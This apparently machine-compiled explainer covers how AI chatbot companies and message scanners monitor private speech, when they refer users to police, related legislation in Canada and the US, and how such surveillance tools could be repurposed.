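# AI monitoring of private speech and the repurposing of surveillance tools

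## What is AI monitoring of private speech?

AI monitoring of private speech is the use of software to automatically read messages, calls, email and chatbot conversations and flag, rank or summarise them for someone else. In September 2026 a Florida woman allegedly told Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, human reviewers read it and reported it to the police, and deputies arrested her at home, according to the arrest report described in *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026). She has been charged with a felony but not convicted.

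Private speech means what people say in settings they expect to be closed, whether or not anyone else can get in. The Florida woman later said she used AI like a "diary", while the sheriff told the public that "you are never truly anonymous". Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share personal data with police when it believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm, but few people have that clause in mind as they type. The difference between what users expect and who can read their words may also matter in court. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* explains that the Florida statute covers a written threat only if another person may view it, so a defence lawyer could question whether a note to a chatbot qualifies.

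Anthropic made a law-enforcement referral, meaning it decided on its own initiative to report a user to the police. With a warrant or subpoena, the state asks for information and the company responds.

### Content and metadata

Content is what people communicate, such as the words of a message, the sound of a call or an attached picture. Metadata is information about the communication, such as who contacted whom, when and where. With a paper letter, the content is inside the envelope and the metadata is on the outside.

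Metadata can reveal a great deal. A list of calls can show who phoned a journalist the day before a leak, or which forty people rang the same organiser the night before a march. Because metadata is structured, agencies could search it by computer long before computers could make sense of a conversation. Officials have sometimes used the distinction between metadata and content to defend surveillance. Glasius (2018), in *We Should Worry About Authoritarian Practices, Not Just Populist Leaders*, recounts how the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ordered companies to hand over metadata. In June 2013 President Obama assured Americans that the agency "cannot listen to your telephone calls", which addressed the content of calls but not the records of them.

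The content of private speech used to be protected in practice because monitoring it required a person to listen. AI removes much of that work. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) point out in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that state surveillance is far older than AI, and that AI changes how much money and labour a state needs to sustain it at scale.

### Where the reading happens

Software can access private speech on the provider's servers, on the user's device, in transit through a state wiretap, or in copies that data brokers sell.

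Chatbot companies monitor conversations on their own servers, which must receive the text in readable form so the model can answer it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company uses automated systems to scan what ChatGPT users write, passes flagged accounts to trained staff, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Providers of ordinary email can similarly read the messages they store.

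Some messaging services, including WhatsApp and Signal, use end-to-end encryption so that they cannot read users' messages. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can unscramble it. Most internet traffic is encrypted between phone and server, but the company running the server holds a key and can read what arrives. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. The company still needs some metadata to know where to deliver the message. End-to-end encryption is a poor fit for chatbots because the recipient is the company's own model, so the company still receives the message in a form it can read.

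The user's device is the one place where an end-to-end encrypted message is always readable, because people write and read it there. Client-side scanning checks content on the device, before encryption or after decryption. Supporters see it as a way to find child-abuse images without giving a company everyone's messages. Opponents answer that encryption protects little if software inspects each message just before the phone encrypts it. Spyware also gets access to messages on the device, without the user's permission, and Glasius lists malware among the NSA's methods.

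A wiretap copies communications as they travel over a network. An agency may have a phone company copy the traffic on one suspect's line, or it may collect in bulk, as the NSA did when it took data from land and undersea cables. If the communications are end-to-end encrypted, a wiretap captures only metadata and scrambled text, so police who want the content must get it from one of the devices.

Data brokers, companies that gather and resell personal information, are the least visible route. The security firm Koi found that eight browser extensions from a single publisher, with more than 8 million users in total, harvested people's conversations with AI chatbots. Some were ad blockers or VPNs, which people install to get more privacy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* reports that the publisher is affiliated with a data broker called BiScience,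 and Koi's researchers said the chats went to third parties for "marketing analytics purposes". End-to-end encryption would not have protected these users, because the extensions copied the chats in their browsers. Governments also buy from data brokers, and several US federal agencies have bought phone-location data this way without a warrant.

### How software picks out a message

The simplest method is to check speech against a list of words. Investigators in the Florida case wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and for threatening content more generally. A word list takes little computing power and is easy to understand, but it cannot distinguish a threat from a quotation of one.

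A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. In hash matching, a service computes the hash of each picture a user sends and compares it with a list of hashes of known forbidden files, usually child-abuse images that investigators have already identified. With the strictest kind of hash, altering one pixel produces a completely different string, so image scanners tend to use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses the picture. Hash matching finds only copies or near copies of files on the list. Because a hash does not show the picture behind it, users have to trust whoever compiles the list.

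Companies use classifiers to find material nobody has seen before. Engineers train a classifier on many labelled examples until it can sort new content into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". The classifier usually gives each item a score, and the company chooses the score above which it will act. Lowering that threshold catches more real threats but also flags more jokes, song lyrics and drafts of crime novels. Because real threats are very rare, even a good classifier can flag more harmless messages than dangerous ones, which is a large part of the reason for having a person review what it flags.

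A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, can do the sorting from a written instruction. It can also summarise a month of one person's conversations or explain why a passage looks worrying. OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. A word list can't detect such patterns. Language models are also easier to redirect, because engineers can rewrite a sentence of the instruction instead of collecting new examples and retraining, as they normally would with a classifier.

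### Four ways of repurposing

Repurposing means using a surveillance tool or record for something other than its original purpose. Scholars call it function creep when it happens gradually and without a new public decision. The use of a speech-monitoring tool can change in four ways, which differ mainly in who makes the change.

Sometimes the same operator starts monitoring for new things. Many people will welcome some of these changes. For example, a company that already looks for planned violence may start looking for users in danger of suicide, and OpenAI now alerts parents in rare cases where its software and reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager. The browser extensions are a worse example. They update automatically, so many users never noticed when the harvesting began.

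Sometimes a tool stays the same but another agency gains access to its results. For example, the tax office opens its files to the police, or the police share a feed with the immigration service. Sania and colleagues count this among the main features that make AI systems useful for repression, particularly where officials combine administrative data and use it for law enforcement and political punishment. European data-protection law tries to prevent this through purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one.

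A new government may inherit the system through a coup, or through an election without anyone breaking a rule. It receives the software, the trained staff and the stored records, including things people wrote years earlier under a government they did not fear. It may also be able to repeal the rules that bound its predecessor, so only records that have already been deleted are safely out of its reach.

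Outsiders can also break into these systems. Collecting flagged conversations creates a store that is valuable to blackmailers and foreign intelligence services. Deliberate weaknesses add to the danger. Glasius reports that the NSA pressed vendors to build backdoors, hidden means of access, into their products, and anyone who finds a backdoor can use it.

A company's good faith mainly helps keep the company itself from widening its monitoring targets, but it offers much less protection against a court order, a new government or a burglar.

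### Authoritarian regimes and authoritarian practices

Political scientists who compare countries usually apply the word "authoritarian" only to regimes that do not hold periodic free and fair elections. By this definition, nothing a democracy's police or spies do can be authoritarian, which is awkward because much of the worry about monitoring concerns democracies. In *What authoritarianism is … and is not* (2018), Glasius identifies three faults in this approach. It treats authoritarianism as merely a lack of democracy, focuses too much on elections, and assumes that only states can be authoritarian.

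Glasius proposes looking at practices instead, and defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of organised action that sabotages accountability to the people an actor controls, either by withholding information from them or by taking away their voice. One of the two examples is the NSA's bulk collection. At a congressional hearing in early 2013, James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, was asked whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He replied, "No, sir, not wittingly." For Glasius, the spying itself was perhaps more illiberal than authoritarian, and the authoritarian element was the pattern of secrecy and false assurance that kept Congress and the public from judging the programme. *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere* (2018) makes the same distinction. It defines illiberal practices as those that injure a person's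 autonomy and dignity, and authoritarian practices as those that sabotage accountability and so threaten democracy.

By this test, the Florida arrest does not look authoritarian, because a published statute defines the offence and a court has appointed a public defender and scheduled a hearing. Someone might still find it illiberal that strangers at a company read a diary. The arrest would look authoritarian if deputies had used the same channel to find people who mocked the sheriff, and then hid how they had found them.

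Glasius defines "authoritarian practice" broadly but warns against stretching the term to cover everything that harms people. For judging speech monitoring, it is more useful to define it narrowly, as the use of state power to silence or punish critics while escaping accountability, under any form of government. The form of government still matters a lot, because courts, newspapers and elections can sometimes end such a practice in a democracy but seldom can elsewhere.

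Sania and colleagues give this approach some empirical support. They traced six AI systems from conception to current use in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable repression in democracies and autocracies alike, in varying combinations, though they had expected sharp differences between types of regime. These features included safeguards that staff ignored and gaps in regulation. They also found that systems split among many parties can escape oversight because nobody answers for the whole. This is relevant to chat monitoring, where a software vendor, a reviewer, a company and a police force may each make part of one decision. However, the researchers picked systems that already fitted a framework of AI-enabled authoritarianism, and none of the six is mainly used to read messages. Their cases can show how a tool comes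 to serve repression, but not how often that happens to tools built for safety.

### The question in dispute

Much of the dispute is about how often surveillance tools are repurposed. The broader question is whether building AI monitoring for safety makes political repression more likely or more severe, and by enough to outweigh the harm the monitoring prevents.

Monitoring tools can increase the expected harm from government repression without making repression more likely. Let *p* be the probability that a government turns on its critics, and *s* the harm it does if that happens. The expected harm is *p*₀ × *s*₀ without the monitoring capability and *p*₁ × *s*₁ with it. The capability adds an expected political harm of *p*₁*s*₁ − *p*₀*s*₀, and critics of monitoring have to show that this exceeds the benefit *B*, the violence and abuse that monitoring prevents. Suppose the probability is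 2 per cent whatever chatbot companies do, but their tools would let a repressive government find twice as many of its critics and so do twice the harm. The expected harm would double, so someone can reject the idea that scanning software turns democracies into dictatorships and still think the software dangerous.

Defenders of monitoring have a strong argument that a repressive government could build or buy such software itself, in which case the safety tool would add little. This argument applies better to the software, which is easy to copy, than to the rest of the system. A working connection to the private conversations of millions of people, with years of stored records and a staff used to reporting on them, is much harder to assemble quickly.

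Monitoring can also cause harm even if nobody repurposes the tools. People may avoid lawful speech or reading because they think someone may be watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A sheriff who announces that no one is truly anonymous may deter some threats and also some honest conversations about anger.

Monitoring has real benefits, but they are hard to measure because nobody can know what would have happened without it. In another Florida case of 2026, OpenAI sent an emergency notice that reached the FBI and then the county police. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* reports that the man had repeatedly told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend, that he was tracking her schedule, and that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. He pleaded guilty to making threats, among other charges. Few people would have wanted OpenAI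 to stay silent, even though he might never have shot her.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a case the company did not report to the police. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's safety team flagged the conversations of a user who later carried out a mass shooting in the province, but judged that they did not meet its threshold for doing so. The size of *B* therefore depends on where companies set that threshold as well as on how well their software detects danger.

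## What do AI companies read in users' chats, and when do they tell the police?

OpenAI added part of its chat monitoring after failing to notice an attacker's chats in time. On 1 January 2025 a US soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosive material outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the blast injured seven people. Five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT how much Tannerite, an explosive, he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. OpenAI found the chats only after the police had identified him, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The company then set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel that alerts its investigators when a user seems to be moving towards something dangerous.

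### From a flag to a police report

In April 2026 OpenAI said that it uses automated systems to look for signs of trouble in what users write and how they behave. The systems include classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a question in steps before answering. OpenAI gave no thresholds for any of them.

Trained reviewers then read what the software has flagged. They look at the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because they can rarely tell from a single line whether someone is planning an attack or writing a thriller. This context improves their judgement, but one flagged message can lead a stranger to read much more of a person's history.

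A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke OpenAI's rules, or pass the case up for closer review. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, looks for others held by the same person, and tries to stop that person from opening more. The user can appeal. Most cases, including bans for violence, end there, and nobody outside the company hears of them.

Staff investigate a small number of cases further, rating the overall risk against structured criteria and consulting mental-health and behavioural experts about the difficult ones. The company refers a case to the police only if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If users talk about harming themselves, the chatbot directs them to local crisis services instead.

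This threshold follows US privacy law fairly closely. Technology companies generally cannot hand over private conversations without a judge's permission, according to The Star, except in cases involving child-exploitation images or emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A company that told the police about every disturbing conversation would take a legal risk and upset its users.

### Tumbler Ridge

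In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI's rules at the time required signs of "credible and imminent planning" before it contacted the police. The company decided the messages did not meet that standard, so it closed the account and did not contact them.

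On 10 February 2026 the same person, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including children at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted Canada's national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), only after the shooting. After the police released the shooter's name, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

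Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting two weeks later. In a letter dated 26 February to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated systems' thresholds.

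According to O'Leary, OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it had probably begun to loosen them before the shooting. The letter does not mention any review of accounts banned under the stricter rule. Such a review might have brought this account to light in time.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had the chance to notify the authorities and potentially prevent the killings. Trained staff did notice the danger eight months ahead, but it is less clear that a report would have prevented the killings, since the police would have received a warning about a teenager with no stated plan. The Tumbler Ridge case also doesn't show how many harmless users would have crossed the lower threshold in the same month, which matters a great deal for deciding where to set it.

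### Two arrests in Florida

OpenAI's referral of the former Goldman Sachs analyst mentioned above, who threatened his ex-girlfriend, is closer to what the threshold was written for. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the arrest warrant, describes how his chats moved from the break-up in March 2026 to a detailed plan to wait for her with flowers in her gym's car park and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. The FBI passed OpenAI's report to the Palm Beach County sheriff about six days before the arrest, and detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent his ex-girlfriend.

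After he pleaded guilty, the judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means the court accepts a plea without entering a formal conviction, and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. His lawyer later said that he owned none of the guns he had told ChatGPT about (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). A reviewer at OpenAI had no way to check this, but the police did. The police also had a frightened woman and a phone full of threats to go with the chats, which makes this a much stronger case than one that rests on chats alone.

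Anthropic reported the woman who used Claude as a diary because it judged her chats to be a credible threat, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). That account doesn't mention imminence, which OpenAI's test also requires. Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share users' data to prevent serious harm, but doesn't specify when it will.

### The published numbers

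OpenAI referred users to law enforcement over 200 times between July and September 2026. It disclosed the figure on 30 October in a blog post about new safeguards. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose which countries and agencies received the reports, how many led to arrests or charges, how many concerned a particular victim, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without figures for earlier quarters, outsiders cannot tell how much the looser criteria have raised the number.

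The company reports more fully on requests from governments. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, cover details like a user's name, email address and payment information, while content requests, such as search warrants, cover chats and files. In an emergency request, an agency seeks urgent data to prevent death or serious injury.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
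|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

The newer figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. For the earlier period, OpenAI also reported handing over data in 146 of the non-content cases, 62 of the content cases and only one of the ten emergencies. US national-security requests are counted separately, and the law allows companies to publish their number only as a broad range, which for OpenAI was 0 to 249.

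All three kinds of request nearly doubled or more than doubled in half a year. Even so, OpenAI made more voluntary referrals in three months than it received demands for chat content in the previous six months. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since one warrant can cover several accounts, but they suggest that OpenAI now sends chats to the police on its own initiative at least as often as a court orders it to.

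Child-safety reports are much more numerous. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, whereas referrals about violence are voluntary. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told The New York Times that in his time there the team contacted law enforcement mainly about child exploitation.

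In judging the violence referrals, it would help most to know how many conversations staff read to produce them, which measures the loss of privacy. It would also help to know the total number of referrals and how many turned out to concern a real danger, which measures the benefit. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when The New York Times reported on it in early 2026, so 200 referrals a quarter is roughly one for every four million users. That rate is low, but the loss of privacy would still be large if staff had read a million people's chats to find those cases.

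OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, aged eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies would matter if the chatbot had encouraged him or if he had been playing out a story with it.

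OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or their error rates.

### Should the law require companies to report?

Except for child-exploitation material, US law generally lets chatbot companies decide whether to report a dangerous user. Marple wants lawmakers to require suspicious-activity reports, like those banks must file about transactions possibly linked to crime. He thinks the police should decide which threats are credible, and that companies have a reason to keep quiet because a report may reveal that their product gave a would-be attacker useful ideas. Giansante makes a similar case for Canada, pointing to banks and to health professionals who must act when a patient poses a serious threat. She argues that companies that set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them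 wrong will tend to do nothing.

Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, believes a legal duty to search users' data could backfire. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not bind a private company that searches its own servers. If the state compelled the search, a court could treat the company as the government's agent. Searching millions of people without warrants would then be hard to defend, and defendants could ask judges to throw out the evidence, so a law meant to catch more attackers might protect some of them.

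This objection applies mainly to a duty to search. A duty to report what a company has already found is much easier to defend. US federal rules on child exploitation, for example, require providers to report material they know about but not to look for it. But under such a rule, a company can avoid reporting anything by not looking. The comparison with banks also has limits. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional privacy interest in their bank's records, but courts have usually given the contents of private messages more protection.

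Mike German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, worries about the number of reports. The police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". If a legal duty led companies to report one weekly user in 100,000, 800 million users would generate 8,000 reports a week, compared with about 15 under OpenAI's present practice. Companies that could be fined for missing a threat, but not for sending a needless report, would have an incentive to send needless reports. OpenAI says it also worries about reports that turn out to be unfounded, because a police interview can be distressing.

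A proposal from the Center on Tech Policy at New York University aims to get serious threats reported without flooding the police with reports. Companies would have to refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the police after a person had reviewed them. They would keep their discretion over material that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users to a crisis line. Each company would also have to publish and follow a policy on escalating violent conversations, but would have no general duty to monitor. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* (the US numbers for mental-health crises and emergencies) summarises the proposal.

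The proposal deals well with Zadig's objection, and its human review would keep down the volume that worries German, but it may not deal with the Tumbler Ridge case. "Specific" is stricter than any wording in OpenAI's present test, which no longer depends on a stated target, means or timing. Under the proposal, the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025 would probably have fallen into the discretionary category, leaving the decision to the company, as it was originally.

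### Legislation in Canada and the United States

Canada has gone further than most countries towards regulating these decisions, though it has not yet passed a law. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June, covers social media and chatbots. It would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, but its list of duties for chatbot companies does not include calling the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will cause death or serious bodily harm. This standard is lower than OpenAI's because it does not require the harm to be imminent.

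Section 51 would require a chatbot to break off at once when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. Section 52 would let the government add measures for such situations by regulation, which could presumably include mandatory reports to the police. Under section 58, companies would have to tell the commission how many police referrals they make and what criteria, if any, they use for them.

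Section 12 of Bill C-34 states that nothing in the bill requires companies to search proactively for harmful content. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal group campaigning against the bill, argues in an Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, that section 51 has that effect, because a service must scrutinise every conversation to know which ones to interrupt. He also expects penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue to push companies into reporting false alarms, giving the police private chats they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

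Neilson is right that section 51 requires software to check every message. He suggests that "crisis intervention services" could include the RCMP, but the section has the chatbot direct the user to a service, not forward the conversation to one. The chatbot could do that without anyone at the company reading or keeping the exchange. His worry about false alarms is stronger, because the guidelines will set an official standard that companies will be reluctant to ignore. The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill engages.

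The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, and much of the argument has been over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. Witnesses at the hearings, including a paediatrician, urged MPs to pass the bill quickly (The Canadian Press, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass*, 2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he appeared in late November. MediaPolicy.ca expects changes to the text (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

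US states have been more active, but their laws deal overwhelmingly with a different problem, emotional harm to users such as dependence, delusions and self-harm. By the end of July 2026, legislators in more than 30 states had introduced almost 100 chatbot bills, and 16 states had passed laws, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Nearly a dozen states require companion chatbots to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and connect users to help such as the 988 line, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. These laws require companies to monitor conversations, but the purpose is to refer users to counselling.

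### How easily could the monitoring widen to political speech?

The detection software would be the easiest part to change. Any word can be added to a blocklist, and a reasoning model can be told to flag insults to a president as easily as threats to a school. OpenAI already looks for much more than violence. Its rules also cover harassment and intimidation, and it has banned China-linked accounts whose users wanted help with surveillance. In October 2026 it added limits that depend on the topic of a conversation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will now give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's reason for asking. It can also end chats that dwell on seriously harming someone. OpenAI had a safety reason for all of these steps and announced the October ones publicly, but none of them required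 a decision by anyone outside the company.

The criteria for a referral are a better barrier. A reviewer who must find a target, a means and a date cannot easily report someone for writing that the government deserves to fall. Once those elements become optional, the decision depends more on the reviewer's impression of the person. OpenAI had a good reason to drop the requirement, since the Tumbler Ridge account apparently lacked those elements, but it gave up a test that an outsider could have checked. It could make referrals partly checkable again by having reviewers record the facts behind each one and letting an independent auditor read a sample.

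Privacy also depends on what the company keeps and sends. If a chatbot interrupts a conversation and keeps no record, a later government has nothing to collect. Tools that study aggregate usage without names do not single out a suspect. A referral that includes only both sides of the relevant conversation exposes less than a copy of the whole account. Bill C-34 would lead companies to keep more, because it would require them to retain all records needed to show that they are complying.

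Police who receive a report can also use it for a different purpose. OpenAI's threshold limits what leaves the company, but OpenAI has little control over a file once the FBI has passed it to a foreign ministry. A direct line to a national police force speeds up urgent warnings, but it would also make it easier for officials to ask for more information.

In some respects the Canadian bill would be hard to extend. The police guidelines and the crisis measures both apply only to death, serious injury or self-harm, so a government that wanted reports about protesters would need Parliament to amend the law. The bill is weaker on transparency, because companies would have to tell the commission the circumstances in which they notified the police but omit them from the published version, to protect investigations. If referrals doubled because companies had started reporting political speech, the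 public could see the increase but not the reason for it.

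## How does message scanning work, and can its target be changed?

A message scanner consists of a program that examines content and a list or trained model that determines what the program flags. The best-known scanners look for child-abuse images. The dispute over repurposing them is largely about how easily someone could replace the list or model without changing the rest.

### Scanning on a server and on a device

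To scan pictures on its server, a company chooses a hashing program and gives it to a curator, an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) acts as a curator in the United States, and the Internet Watch Foundation does so in Britain. The curator runs the program over its collection and returns only the hashes, so the company never has to possess the pictures. The server compares users' uploads with that list, reviewers check the matches, and the company reports confirmed cases. The curator keeps adding new hashes.

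In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers (2021) compare this with client-side scanning. The steps are nearly the same, but the company sends the list to every phone in a software update, and the phone checks each picture before encrypting it. A match will probably go to a server for a second automated check, and then perhaps to a reviewer. In other versions, the phone only warns the user or alerts a child's parent.

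A server can examine only what users send to it, whereas scanning software on a phone could in principle examine any file there, including notes the owner never meant to share. Scanning on the phone also makes the scanner easier to defeat, because people can take apart a program that runs on their own device. A company that scans on its own servers can keep its method secret and look for patterns across millions of accounts, as spam filters do.

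### Matching known images

A perceptual hashing program *H* turns an image *X* into a short string of numbers, *H(X)*. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, give the usual rule for a match. The scanner flags *X* if the list contains a hash *d* for which

*f*(*H(X)*, *d*) < *T*

where *f* measures how far apart two hashes are and *T* is a threshold. If the hashes consist of ones and zeros, *f* is usually the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose *T* is 10. A cropped copy of a listed picture whose hash differs in four places counts as a match, and an unrelated photo that differs in thirty does not. Raising *T* catches more heavily edited copies but also more unrelated pictures.

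Some errors are unavoidable, because a hash holds much less information than a picture and two different pictures can have the same hash. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) therefore treats human checking as important wherever a false match could do serious harm. People can also cause errors deliberately. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly invisible changes hid 99.9 per cent of the test images from a scanner. Others have made harmless pictures that match a listed hash, which could flood reviewers with false alarms or get an innocent person reported.

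### Finding new images and grooming

Companies use classifiers to find abuse images that are not on any list, and to detect grooming, in which an adult persuades a child to send such images or to meet. Grooming is harder to detect because each message may look innocent. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined unsafe messages that had got past the filters of Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Grooming was the largest category among the messages reviewed. In one example, a player moved from wanting to see another player, to asking about location, to proposing a meeting. Simple word lists also do badly. Europol, the EU's police agency, searches text using a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, and Abelson and colleagues expect that such a list on everyone's phone would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

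*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) makes the most detailed case by government officials for using these tools on encrypted services. Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent agency GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications. They wrote in their own names, and the paper is not a statement of government policy. They divide online child abuse into seven types, from teenagers willingly swapping pictures to adults paying to direct live abuse, and argue that the public debate has focused too much on offenders sharing known images.

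One proposal for countering grooming is a language model that runs entirely on the child's phone. If a conversation seems to be becoming dangerous, the phone warns the child and encourages them to report it. The company sees the messages only if the child reports them. Unlike an offender, a child has little reason to disable the software.

### Apple's 2021 plan

In August 2021 Apple announced a client-side scanner that could have reached more than a billion devices. It would have checked photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, so users could have avoided it by turning that service off. Apple (2021) described in detail the scanner's design and how someone might abuse it.

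Every iPhone would carry the same encrypted list of hashes in its operating system. Apple would include a hash only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted it independently, so no single government could add a picture by pressuring its own national organisation. During an upload, a program called NeuralHash would compute the photo's hash and compare it with the list. The cryptography would keep the result hidden from the phone, which would send it to Apple in an encrypted packet with a low-resolution copy of the photo.

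Apple's servers could open these packets only after about 30 photos in one account had matched, and then only the packets for matching photos. Below that number, Apple could not count the matches because the phone would mix in dummy packets. Once an account reached the threshold, a second hashing program would recheck the low-resolution copies and a human reviewer would look at them. If the reviewer confirmed that they showed child abuse, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC.

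Apple chose the threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. NeuralHash had produced three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photos, but Apple cautiously assumed a rate about thirty times higher, one in a million. A library of a million photos would then produce about one false match, and 30 would be almost impossible. This reasoning works best if errors are independent, and a burst of 30 nearly identical shots might all match the same listed hash. The second program and the reviewer would have to catch such cases.

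Apple acknowledged that someone might add other pictures to the list, by mistake or under coercion. It promised to refuse any request to add them, and repeated the promise in an FAQ reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Publishes FAQ to Address Concerns About CSAM Detection and Messages Scanning* (2021). It also argued that adding such a picture would achieve little unless someone coerced the reviewers too, since they would see that the flagged photos were not abuse images.

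Critics doubted that Apple could keep the promise. Abelson and colleagues praised the company's openness and engineering but pointed out that it had given way to governments before. It had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under the control of a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Friendly governments could also get around the two-country rule by submitting the same hashes, and the researchers asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus did so. Outsiders extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhones in about two weeks. Within 48 hours of its publication, anonymous programmers had made harmless pictures that matched chosen hashes.

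Apple delayed the launch, then dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In August 2023 the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group, urged the company to bring it back. Apple (2023) replied by warning of a "slippery slope of unintended consequences". Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning for one type of content could create a desire to search other encrypted services for other types. He asked how users could be sure that a surveillance tool had not been "reconfigured to surveil for other content such as political activity". He also feared that scanning would give data thieves new ways to break in.

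Apple had answered the question about reconfiguration at length in 2021, and the letter does not explain which of the earlier safeguards had proved inadequate. Apple also benefits commercially from a reputation for privacy. Still, Apple designed the safeguards, so its decision that they were not enough is stronger evidence than the same conclusion from a long-standing opponent.

Apple kept a different kind of client-side scanner. On children's accounts, its Communication Safety feature detects nudity in pictures and videos, warns the child and offers help, without giving Apple access to the content. To turn this into a surveillance tool, someone would have to change both what it detects and where the results go.

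Apple's decision to drop the iCloud plan has led to lawsuits. West Virginia accuses the company of business practices that protect abuse material, and on 7 July 2026 Douglas reported that the state's case would stay in state court (*Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 2026). A week later, a judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse material on iCloud, saying that protecting children was a job for lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

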